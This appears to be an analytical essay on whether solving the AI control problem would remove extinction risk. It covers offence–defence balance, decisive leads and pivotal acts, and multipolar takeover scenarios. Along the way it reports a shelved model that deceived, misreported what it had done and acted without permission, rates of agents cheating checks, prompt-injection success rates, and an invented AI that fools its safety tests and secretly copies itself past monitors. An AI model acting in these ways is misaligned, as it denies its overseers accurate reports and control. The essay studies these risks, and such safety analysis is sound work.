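# Would solving the AI control problem remove the risk of human extinction? The role of the offence–defence balance

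## The question, and what it would mean to solve the control problem

The AI control problem is the problem of ensuring that a very capable AI does what its makers or operators intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, quotes Bostrom's definition of it as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do". Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general fields. He thought such a system could acquire both a reason to eliminate humanity and the means to do it.

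Many writers since then have treated the control problem as the whole of the extinction risk from AI, so that the danger ends once engineers can make an AI do what its operators want. This view assumes both that an uncontrolled AI could kill everyone and that nothing else about advanced AI could. A person can accept the first claim and doubt the second, which raises the question of how much risk of human extinction would remain if someone solved the control problem.

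Bostrom used "control" broadly, to cover both constraining a superintelligence, for instance by isolating it from the outside world, and giving it suitable motives. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) instead discusses the control problem and the alignment problem under separate headings. Bostrom's broad sense suits the question better because it covers every failure of the machine itself, so any risk that remains after the problem is solved must come from somewhere else.

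*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes alignment as the problem of ensuring that an AI behaves well in accordance with the values of another entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The choice of entity separates intent alignment from value alignment. An intent-aligned AI tries to do whatever its operator wants, so it would help a cult start a plague if asked. A value-aligned AI pursues what is good for people in general, even against its operator's orders, so it would refuse.

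Solving the control problem ensures intent alignment. It ensures value alignment only if developers want that and can specify it, and *ARCHES* concedes that alignment with a group as divided as humanity is hard even to define. If machines obeyed perfectly, preventing deliberate misuse would still depend on the people giving the orders.

### Four meanings of "solved"

People who say that control is "solved" may mean any of four things:

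- A method exists. Somebody knows how to build a very capable AI that does what its operator intends.
- The leading developer uses the method.
- Every developer of dangerous AI uses it.
- The method keeps working for each successor system as AI grows more capable.

A method for controlling AI protects people only if developers use it. A company that fears losing a race may skip a slow or expensive safety step even when it knows how to take it. If the leading developer does take the step, its own system is safe, but a rival's may not be, and human survival then depends on whether the controlled AI can contain the uncontrolled one. The threat from rogue AI is removed only when every developer of dangerous AI uses the method, and even then only for the current generation of systems.

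Agar argued that the same progress that creates the control problem will also solve it, because machines will gain the ability to form and carry out plans gradually, and developers will deal with clumsy agents long before sophisticated ones. This is a reason to think that a method will exist, but a much weaker reason to think that every developer will use it or that it will keep working.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are more pessimistic in *AI Survival Stories*, and much of their pessimism is about whether a solution would last. They argue that old safety techniques may not scale to stronger systems, so each step in capability can begin a period in which safety lags behind the danger. They also see no natural stopping point, because if today's systems are safe, researchers will take that as a licence to build more powerful ones.

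The answer to the main question therefore depends on what "solved" means. Suppose researchers solved control and AI killed everyone anyway. If "solved" means that a method existed, somebody's failure to use it explains the outcome. If it means that every developer used the method and it never stopped working, a rogue AI cannot have caused the deaths, so they must have resulted from human decisions or from a process that nobody directed.

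In late 2026 developers were still some way from solving the control problem. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September. Training restarted on 1 October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, explained that the model had fallen short of the company's required level in tests of alignment, meaning how faithfully a system does what people want of it, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, at times misreporting what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. In November OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it could not yet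 fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depended heavily on security and isolation while a model was in research. These were failures of intent alignment, the narrower goal, in systems well short of superintelligence. A solution to the control problem is still hypothetical, and the risk that would remain after it is conditional on finding one.

### Where control enters the argument for AI risk

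Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the standard case for AI risk to two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

If both premises are true, AI will destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues describe four "survival stories", each a way for one of the premises to fail. The first premise fails if scientific barriers stop progress, or if humanity bans the research. The second fails if the goals of powerful AIs keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or if people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would (oversight).

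The control problem concerns the second premise. Alignment and oversight together cover roughly what Bostrom meant by control. Solving it would not affect the first premise. Extremely powerful AI would still exist, and somebody would command it.

Cappelen and colleagues name two especially salient routes to destruction: misuse by a terrorist group and a rogue misaligned AI. A scientific barrier, as they define it, would block both. Intent alignment would block only the second, because an AI that obeys a terrorist is aligned with the terrorist. In a footnote, they allow that some cases of misuse might count as destruction by a cause other than AI, which is a reasonable way to keep their taxonomy tidy. But it also means that humanity can die out even if the second premise is false, so the two-premise argument is no longer a guide to the remaining risk.

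Their arithmetic has the same limit. They estimate the probability of doom by multiplying the chances that each survival story fails, given that the ones before it have failed. If each of the four has a 50% chance of success, the probability of doom is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. If each has only a 10% chance, it is about 66%. If alignment is certain to succeed, one factor is zero, so the probability of doom is also zero. This holds whatever terrorists or generals do, because the model has no term for risks beyond control.

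Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in a reply to their critics. They note that the United States and China might fall into a nuclear war over the race to build AI without either country ever developing a powerful system. They aimed to think through how humanity survives AI, not to list every way it could fail to survive.

### The remaining risk

A different decomposition makes room for the missing term. Let E be extinction within some chosen period, and C the event that control is solved. Then

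P(E) = P(not C) · P(E | not C) + P(C) · P(E | C).

The first product is the risk from futures in which control fails, and the second is the risk from futures in which it succeeds. P(E | C) is the probability of extinction given that control is solved, and "control removes the risk" means that this probability is near zero. The claim that control *lowers* the risk is far weaker, since it requires only that P(E | C) be smaller than P(E | not C).

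Some invented numbers show how much the risk that remains after solving control matters. Suppose there is an 80% chance of solving control, and a 30% chance of extinction if it isn't solved. Failed control then contributes 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percentage points, to the total risk of extinction. If the remaining risk is 0.1%, solved control adds less than a tenth of a point, and anyone worried about extinction should work on control and little else. If the remaining risk is 10%, solved control adds 8 points. The total is then 14%, more than half of it from futures in which control is solved, and raising the chance of solving control to 100% would only lower the total to 10%.

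C must keep the same one of the four meanings of "solved" throughout the formula. A more demanding meaning lowers P(C) and should also lower P(E | C), because fewer uncontrolled machines remain in the futures that count as successes. The period also matters, because small risks accumulate over the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues consider. A steady 1% risk per century comes to about 26% over three thousand years. Finally, a conditional probability does not measure the causal effect of control. The futures in which people solve control may also be the ones in which they are careful about other things, which would make control look more protective than it is. Controlled AI could also reduce dangers unrelated to AI. Cappelen and colleagues mention in passing that sophisticated AI might lower the chance of humanity's destruction by other means.

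E, human extinction, is the death of all humans. Bostrom's "existential risk" is wider. His 2013 definition, quoted by Druzin and colleagues, also includes the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable future development. Agar, however, summarising Bostrom, tells his readers to take "existential catastrophe" as "human extinction". Cappelen and colleagues use "existential risk" to cover extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, so their percentages are not estimates of the probability of extinction. They acknowledge that a stricter notion of doom would have a lower probability.

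The distinction between existential catastrophe and extinction matters more once the control problem is solved. A ruler with obedient machines might establish a permanent tyranny, which would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone were still alive. A war that killed 99% of people would not cause extinction, since about 80 million would survive. Solving the control problem could therefore leave a large existential risk but a small risk of extinction, so an argument that the first is large does not show that the second is.

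An uncontrolled second AI is the most obvious thing that could keep P(E | C) above zero, though only if "solved" means something less than universal and lasting use of the method. People could also use a controlled AI deliberately to cause mass death, or recklessly for something that risks it. (Bostrom's later vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some level of technology makes devastation almost certain under present institutions, is partly about such people.) States may also go to war, each with AI that faithfully serves its own government.

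Harm may also come without an attacker. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, sorts most of these risks by what a technology's creators intended and whether the technology serves those intentions well. Control is a remedy when the technology serves them badly. But the taxonomy has a separate category for harm for which no single institution is primarily responsible, and it is hard to say whose control would help in those cases.

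Naming a route to extinction does not give us a reason to expect it to happen. Svarc makes a similar point against Cappelen and colleagues in *Defending Alignment*. He observes that nation-states have long-term goals, favour some people over others and come into serious conflict, yet nobody infers from this alone that they will destroy humanity. He would want a mechanism, which includes both an instrument capable of doing it, such as nuclear weapons, and an account of the psychology of the people in charge of it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that over thousands of years states pose serious risks of extinction-level catastrophe. They may be right, but Svarc's demand is fair and applies equally to the remaining risk. Each route needs a means of killing everyone, and either somebody who would use it or a process that would have the same effect without anyone deciding to use it.

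### The offence–defence balance

When a human or machine attacks, much depends on how hard the attack is to stop. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, define the offence–defence balance informally as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. They quote an example from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, in which the balance is 3:1 if a state must invest $3 million in military capabilities to successfully attack a defending state that has invested $1 million. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, use a similar ratio of what an attacker must spend to take territory to what the defender has spent on its forces. In both versions, a higher ratio means defence is easier.

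Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, uses a small calculation to show why the force ratio needed for conquest matters. Suppose that the balance of forces between two states swings from 2:1 to 1:2. If an attacker needs 3:1 to conquer, the swing matters little, because neither state could conquer the other before or after it. If an attacker needs only 1.5:1, the state that could have conquered its neighbour before the swing can now be conquered by it.

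Van Evera adds that conquest is almost never easier than defence, so he calls a situation "offense dominant" when conquest is easier than usual. A stronger definition is more useful for extinction risk, one that requires the attacker to be able to succeed while spending much less than the defender. A small group can threaten the whole world only if it does not have to match the world's spending.

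Garfinkel and Dafoe define each offence–defence balance relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, so no single balance covers all attacks. Two countries may be safe from each other's armies but defenceless against each other's missiles. Changing the objective alone can also change the balance, and most of the older literature is about capturing territory. Someone who wants to kill every human does not need to hold territory, which makes the task easier than conquest in that respect. But the attacker has to reach everyone, including submarine crews and the inhabitants of remote islands, while the defenders succeed if enough people survive for the population to recover, so an attack that no city could withstand might still fail to cause extinction.

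## One controlled superintelligence without a rival

Solving the control problem would do most for human survival if one project built a superintelligence well before anyone else. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued that the first superintelligence might have no rival, because it would plan better than any opponent and could invent technologies nobody else had. It could then reduce or eliminate other threats to human survival. His main example of such a threat was advanced nanotechnology, which means building machines at the scale of molecules, and which he feared people would use in war or terrorism. He also expected a superintelligence to develop weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely.

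In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) sorted plans for reducing the danger by whether they need cooperation from everyone, from a majority, or only from a small group with enough talent and money. He thought plans that need everyone were unworkable, because a single defector can defeat them. But a small group could protect the whole world if there is what he called a first-mover effect. This requires that the first AI to pass some threshold of ability could wipe out humanity if hostile, and could stop any later hostile AI if friendly.

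If Yudkowsky was right, it isn't necessary for every developer to use a method of control. It is enough that the leading developer uses it and that it keeps working as the AI grows stronger. The argument then runs as follows:

1. One project gains a decisive lead over all others.
2. Its AI obeys the people who command it.
3. Those people want humanity to survive.
4. They use the AI to detect and stop every other dangerous project.
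5. They also use it to reduce natural risks and the risks from other technologies.

If all five steps hold, the remaining risk of extinction is close to zero. Solving the control problem guarantees only the second step. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both had a value-aligned AI in mind. If the AI is only intent-aligned, the argument also depends on the third step.

### Decisive leads, singletons and pivotal acts

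In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a lead decisive when it would let a project achieve complete domination of the world. The holder of such a lead could form a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which no rival can challenge. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. Each would have the power to solve problems that separate states fail to solve, such as arms races.

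A pivotal act is more limited. It is a single decisive action by the holder of a powerful AI that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky's usual example is destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. He uses this to show how much power such an act would take, and does not recommend it. The holder could in principle give up power afterwards. But people can build new chips, so somebody would have to keep watch and be able to intervene again. An agency that could do that indefinitely would be close to a singleton.

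The fifth step relies on Bostrom's distinction, in the strategy chapter of *Superintelligence*, between "state risks", which grow with the time people spend in a vulnerable condition, and "step risks", which come with a particular transition. Asteroid impacts are a state risk because every century without a way to deflect asteroids adds to the total risk. A singleton with a superintelligence could end many state risks by inventing defences against them. For natural threats the gain would be small, because humans have survived them for some 3,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction were as high as 0.1% a century, the chance of lasting that long would have been about 5%. Most of the benefit would therefore have to come from reducing the dangers people create.

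### Why the offence–defence balance matters less after the lead is secure

A pivotal act is usually an attack on projects that may resist, so the offence–defence balance affects whether it succeeds. If attack is easy, the leader can disable its rivals with little effort, but a rival that foresees this lead can also strike the leader's data centres first. A weaker state with well-protected forces might hold out against a stronger AI if defence is easy, and the lead might never become decisive.

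Once a singleton exists, no rival has the forces to contest it, so the offence–defence balance loses most of its importance. Suppose some weapon lets an attacker succeed by spending a thousandth of what the defender spends. This would be extremely dangerous in a world of many armed states and groups, but under a singleton it is dangerous only if someone can gather those resources unnoticed. The singleton can stop almost any plot it finds early enough, so its security depends on detection.

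How much surveillance this takes depends on the weapon. A project to train a rival superintelligence would need many chips and a lot of electricity, which an AI with access to satellite images and sales records could probably trace. A weapon that one person could make at home would leave far fewer traces, so the singleton would have to watch nearly everyone to stop it. "No rival" therefore has to cover small groups and members of the singleton's own staff as well as competing states.

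### Can one developer get far enough ahead?

Bostrom argued in 2014 that whether the leading project ends up without a rival depends on how its lead compares with the length of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. A project with a three-month lead would finish a two-week takeoff before the runner-up had started, but in a five-year takeoff the two would go through almost all of it together, with plenty of time to copy, spy on or attack each other. In the technology races Bostrom surveyed, the leader was typically between a few months and a few years ahead. The United States tested an atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik less than four months before the first American satellite.

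The economist Robin Hanson doubted that any project could advance faster than the rest of the world. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he described an imaginary company, UberTool, that would secretly use its tools to make better tools until it could take over much of the world economy. He compared it with the laboratory of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, which had pursued self-improving tools in the 1960s without gaining any such advantage. Hanson thought that useful improvements come from many places and spread. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to rewrite itself would be different, because each improvement would make it more intelligent as well as better equipped.

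By late 2026 AI was speeding up its own development, though people still directed the work. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of the company that makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but was very unsure of that number. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that forecast.

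A faster pace gives a developer a longer lead only if its rivals don't speed up too, and METR studied only one company. If every developer doubles its pace, a rival three months behind stays three months behind, although those three months now contain as much progress as six did before. If only Anthropic doubles its pace, each year it pulls ahead of everyone else by another year's progress at the old rate.

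So far the leading developers have kept up with one another. In September Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra equal with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its main index. In November Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which had been ahead of Anthropic's models, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its next model then beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of multistep professional work.

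Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also only months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each one with the first publicly available proprietary model to score at least as high. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and estimated a gap of about 4.4 months, Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla promotes open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's independent estimate of four months. The gap is wider in hacking, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

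A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in what models can do. British and American government institutes tested models on 41 flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. The leading US models gained full control of the target system in 20 cases, and the open-weight Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Results like this make it easier to imagine that a short lead could be decisive. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, two AIs are almost level, but the first develops nanotechnology six hours before the second and uses the time to disable its rival's research.

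Public comparisons also leave out systems that companies keep private. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Other companies have private models too, so an outsider can't tell whether the real gap is wider or narrower than the public one. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it might give others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The company evidently believes it knows things its rivals don't. If it does, a leak or a successful spy could shorten its lead.

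None of this amounts to a decisive lead, because a developer a few points ahead on an index cannot disarm a nuclear power or shut down its competitors. Defenders of the argument can reply that the decisive period has not begun, and that progress will be much faster when AI does the research without human help. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts that point less than a year away. But METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

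The argument needs a large speed-up. Suppose takeoff requires five years of progress at the old pace. At twice the pace it would take two and a half years, far longer than any lead now visible. To fit it into a three-month lead, the leader would have to work at 20 times the old pace, and its rivals would have to fail to follow. METR's report makes this more plausible than it was when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it, but a doubling is much smaller than the 20-fold speed-up required.

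A decisive lead could also come from agreement. If the main developers merged their projects, or governments made them do so, the joint project would have few serious competitors and could move slowly without losing its lead. The Indian Express reported that in 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary slowdown. But supporting a slowdown is a much smaller step than giving up a separate project, and President Trump disagreed even with the slowdown.

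### Would the holders dare to act?

A project might gain a decisive lead and not use it. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, but it did not use force to stop the Soviet Union from building them. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union did not accept. Bostrom discusses this period in *Superintelligence* and gives several reasons why human leaders hold back. They may not want to gamble what they already have, may think aggression is wrong, and may be unsure how strong they are. They also have to persuade their own organisations to go along.

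The defenders reply that the American nuclear monopoly was a poor model of a decisive lead. The United States had few bombs at first, and a war with the Soviet Union would have been long and bloody. A superintelligence could predict much more accurately whether a plan would work. It might also find a plan that killed nobody, such as disabling the chips in rival data centres or setting up inspections that other governments would accept.

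This is convincing if the lead is enormous, but less so if it is modest. Holders who are unsure of their advantage risk losing it if they wait and failing if they act. A failed attempt to disable a nuclear-armed state's AI might start a nuclear war. The attempt to end all other risks could therefore be the most dangerous moment in the scenario, and the danger would be greatest if the holders were strong enough to try but too weak to be sure of success.

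### Mistaken orders

People can give a bad order to an AI that obeys perfectly. Bostrom warned in 2003 that a superintelligence might bring about a "false utopia", a world that people thought they wanted but in which they had irreversibly lost something essential. He suggested that the people controlling it could ask the superintelligence to work out what they really meant, or how they would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time.

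An intent-aligned AI already does much of this, since an operator who asks for an end to disease does not want it to kill all the patients. Such deadly misunderstandings are failures of control, so solving control mostly removes them. But an operator can also understand a danger and accept it. If an obedient AI warns that an experiment has a 2% chance of killing everyone and the operator orders it to go ahead, the AI will run the experiment.

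A singleton has the advantage of not needing to hurry. Actors take such gambles largely because they fear a rival will take them first, and a singleton has no rivals. It could test a technology on a small scale and wait decades before using it widely. But it would have no equal to object if it chose not to wait, and its mistakes could affect the whole world at once.

### What the holders might want

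The third step depends very little on the holders being good people. In 2003 Bostrom warned that developers might build a superintelligence to serve only themselves or whoever had commissioned it. That could be a disaster for everybody else, and holders who used their position to seize power would be hard to remove. But far more people would like to rule the world than to kill everyone in it. Selfish people usually want to go on living, and they want other people around, if only to rule over them.

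The risk grows with time, because a singleton may last for thousands of years and the people who control it will change. If the AI obeys whoever is in charge, a single holder who wants everyone dead is enough to cause extinction. Suppose that power passes to a new holder every 30 years, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wanting this. Over 3,000 years, the chance that at least one of the hundred holders wants it is about 1%.

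Defenders of the argument can answer that an early controller of the AI could order it to refuse any later command to kill everyone. This would probably work, but it would add a small amount of value alignment to control, because the AI would then put people's survival above its operator's wishes. The controller could also order it to refuse the gamble with the 2% risk. With these limits and a decisive lead, the risk of extinction would be very low. People might still have no freedom at all, because all five steps of the argument would hold under a tyrant who wants living subjects, crushes every rival project and deflects asteroids.

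## Many controlled AIs and one that is not

If no project gains a decisive lead, or if the leader decides not to use it, many people will own powerful AIs. Some of these AIs may disobey their operators, and some may obey operators who want to do harm. Human survival then depends on whether the other AIs can stop the dangerous ones.

Developers already differ widely in how well they control their models. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which tests how often AI agents cheat by passing a check without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

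Cheating on a test is far less serious than attacking humanity. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* explains that Gray Swan treats it as a warning because models often learn the habit in training and may carry it into work where more is at stake. Even at the lowest rate, an agent with 20 chances a day to cheat would do so about once a week if that rate held in ordinary use. Tests can also miss cheating, so UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which uses an AI monitor to look for it in its own evaluations, treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

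The tracker also measures prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI reads. An AI that follows them is no longer under its operator's control. Attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about three months behind the leading proprietary models in ability, but its developer is much further behind in protecting it from outsiders. If the same pattern holds for stronger systems, the leading developer may solve control while others release powerful AIs without having solved it.

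### If whoever attacks first wins

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Seth Herd, 2024) argues that disaster might follow even if people can make AIs obey. Herd expects the people who run AI projects to build AIs that follow orders, because they like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's. He also thinks such AIs are easier to build than value-aligned ones. If AI improves fairly slowly, the first obedient AI will be too weak for a clean pivotal act. It would have to sabotage rival projects by conventional means and then watch for new ones, and the attempt could fail or lead to nuclear war. The people in charge may be too afraid to try. A government would be more willing, but its attempt would be more likely to escalate.

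If nobody acts, AIs that can repeatedly improve themselves will spread to more and more owners, until one owner tells an AI to hide, grow stronger and take over. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody attacked. In a repeated game, players can punish an attacker in the next round, but here there may be no next round, so whoever attacks first probably wins. Herd fears that the first attacker will be the worst of the owners, because decent people hesitate to risk mass death. The result could be extinction or a permanent dystopia.

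War could break out even if almost every owner prefers peace. Suppose an owner values peace at 80, winning by a surprise attack at 60 and being the victim of one at 0. If p is the chance that somebody else attacks, waiting is worth 80 × (1 − p), so attacking is better once p is above 25%. If each of the other owners has a 2% chance of attacking, p is about 8% with five owners in all and 32% with twenty, so an owner who would wait in the group of five would attack in the group of twenty.

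One reader objected that two of Herd's premises conflict. If the first attack wins and keeps all rivals from coming back, it is a pivotal act, so pivotal acts cannot be very difficult. If they are too difficult, the attacker can't stop other people from building new AIs, and the victory won't last.

Herd answered that a pivotal act might be possible but bloody, so decent people would put it off until it had become even bloodier. He added that many owners might have the ability and only the worst of them might use it. The objection also doesn't account for growing abilities, since an act that is too hard for the first owner may be feasible for the tenth a few years later. A protector also has to stop every dangerous project and leave people alive, while an attacker who doesn't care who survives can use cruder methods.

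But Herd revised his conclusion two days after publishing the post. He added that the danger now seemed so obvious to him that the first groups to control such AIs would probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread, even if it was risky. He hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits of AI so that other governments accept it, and use their obedient AIs to work out value alignment. He thinks humanity could live with a handful of superintelligences under different governments, but not indefinitely. The world has survived a similar standoff with nuclear weapons, though with only nine participants so far.

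### Defenders who have to obey the law

Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, ask whether intent-aligned AIs could protect people from a hostile one powerful enough to take over. They propose three kinds of protection: defences for particular domains such as computer networks and public health, research and monitoring to keep AIs themselves safe, and tools that help people make better decisions in a crisis. None of these layers has to be perfect, because an attack succeeds only if it gets through all of them, which safety engineers call the Swiss cheese model.

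They illustrate this with an invented logistics AI, LogiCore-7, which passes its developer's safety tests and then secretly spreads copies of itself through its customers' systems. Network monitors detect unusual traffic, a separate monitor detects excessive computing use, and human operators isolate the AI in time. The example shows how the layers are supposed to work together, but it isn't evidence that they would. It assumes that an AI able to fool its developer's tests could not also fool the monitors.

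An intent-aligned AI answers to people who have to obey the law, and Barten and Martin see this as a serious handicap. A hostile AI can steal money and break into computers to gain resources. The defender's legal powers depend on who runs it:

- A security company can protect its clients' systems but has few powers outside them.
- The police can act only on their own territory, and only after somebody has broken a law.
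- An army can act abroad, but a foreign government may treat this as an act of war.
- A secret service has more freedom, with a similar risk of escalation if anyone discovers what it has done.
- An AI that had taken over the functions of a state could do whatever the constitution allowed, but it isn't clear that citizens would accept one.

Defenders also have advantages that a hostile AI lacks, including legal access to money and staff, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. A government could give them wider powers in an emergency. But the law also protects AI owners. If an owner believes that the world would be better off under their AI, or denies that it is dangerous, defenders may have no right to interfere with it until it does something illegal. Barten and Martin point out that an AI might in principle take over by persuasion alone, without breaking any law.

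Intent-aligned AI adds little to people's power to prevent a dangerous project. A government with enough political support can already shut one down before its AI is released, and if that support is lacking, a shutdown will still be illegal however capable the defenders' AI is. The defenders' AI matters more after a release, when it might prevent or at least delay a takeover.

Barten and Martin also estimate who has the advantage in each domain. They call these ratings speculative.

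| Domain | Balance today | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours offence | Whether people can detect a new disease and respond to it fast enough |
| Computer security | Moderately favours offence | Whether mathematical checking of software can work on a large scale, and how quickly defenders adopt it |
| Mass persuasion | Unclear, perhaps favours offence | Whether true claims tend to win out over false ones |
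| Persuasion of individuals | Unclear | Whether an AI adviser can reliably recognise manipulation |
| Physical attack | Depends on the situation | How fast defenders can buy equipment and respond, and whether someone invents new weapons |
| Control of parts of the economy | Uncertain | How much money and property a hostile AI would need |

None of the six favours defence. But the ratings describe the balance between attackers and defenders in general, and an attacker may have the advantage in small attacks without being able to kill everyone. Most computer crime, for example, does not threaten anybody's life. (Later sections take up the evidence on software and on disease.)

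Herd commented that such defences would work against AIs of roughly human ability but not against a superintelligence that could invent new strategies. He thought they might still make people safer for months to years.

### The weakest front

Layers of defence help only if the attacker has to get through all of them. Barten and Martin express the problem as a "single domain theorem": if offence can win in just one domain that is sufficient for takeover, the whole defence fails.

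If winning in one domain is sufficient for takeover, then by definition an attacker that wins there takes over. The empirical questions are whether any domain is sufficient by itself, and whether an attacker would win in it. Winning in computer security might not be sufficient if people could disconnect the affected machines and keep supplying food and water by hand. Even if winning in a domain were sufficient for takeover, it might not be sufficient for extinction.

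Suppose an attack has to pass three independent layers of defence, and each misses 10% of attacks. Only 0.1% of attacks then get through. But if the attacker can choose among six routes, and one of them has only a single layer, 10% of attacks on that route succeed. Adding a fourth layer to the other five routes doesn't change that. Layers may also share a weakness, and then their failure rates can't simply be multiplied. For instance, two monitors built on the same AI model may both miss the same trick.

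Eli Tyre, in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, gives two conditions under which such defences would fail and a pivotal act would be necessary. Some way of fighting must favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and people must be able to prepare for it with few resources or in secret.

The advantage of intelligence is separate from the offence–defence balance. Tyre imagines two AIs that each command a fleet of drones, and asks how many extra drones the less intelligent AI would need to make up for its worse tactics. If a few would be enough, the defenders' greater resources would protect them. If the less intelligent AI would need a thousand times as many, the defenders could lose to a slightly more intelligent opponent even when attack is no easier than defence.

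The cost of building a weapon determines whether governments can enforce a ban on it. Nuclear weapons strongly favour offence, but they require scarce uranium and are complicated to develop, and only about nine states have them. A ban on an equally powerful weapon that anyone could build cheaply would be far harder to enforce.

Tyre thinks the conditions will probably hold. An attacker can choose any front, while defenders have to protect them all, so the attacker needs only one front where attack has the advantage. New technology also keeps changing the balance. Even if defence has the advantage when the first AIs capable of advanced science appear, their successors may find a new means of attack within months.

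Tyre is less sure that the weakest front decides the whole conflict. One of his readers pointed out that Russia could also choose among many ways of attacking Ukraine and still failed to defeat it. In the First World War, German submarines did enormous damage to Allied shipping, but Germany lost the war. Tyre replies that aggressors usually want to conquer their victims rather than annihilate them, and that Russia's nuclear weapons would be enough to annihilate Ukraine. This reply is good if the attacker is a machine with no use for people, but weaker if the attacker is a human who owns an obedient AI, because such a person usually wants something that other people have.

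The AI researcher Steve Byrnes reached a similar conclusion to Tyre and Herd in his 2022 post *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*. According to Herd, Byrnes concentrates on a completely ruthless attack by a misaligned AI, early on, before people have had time to strengthen society and its computer networks. The attack would work mainly by provoking a full nuclear exchange. Because it would use weapons that already exist, defenders could not rely on the cost of developing new ones to prevent it. Herd considers this less likely than his own scenario, because he expects AIs to follow instructions and the first people in charge of them to avoid an apocalyptic attack.

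Universal and lasting control of AI would remove the danger that Byrnes describes, but not the one that Herd describes, because Herd's attacker is a person with an obedient AI.

### Why the defenders might win

The defenders will probably have far more resources than the attacker. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) explains why that could be decisive. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99% and are divided into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, each can expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, and humans keep 99% of the total. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with the same resources could use a similar one.

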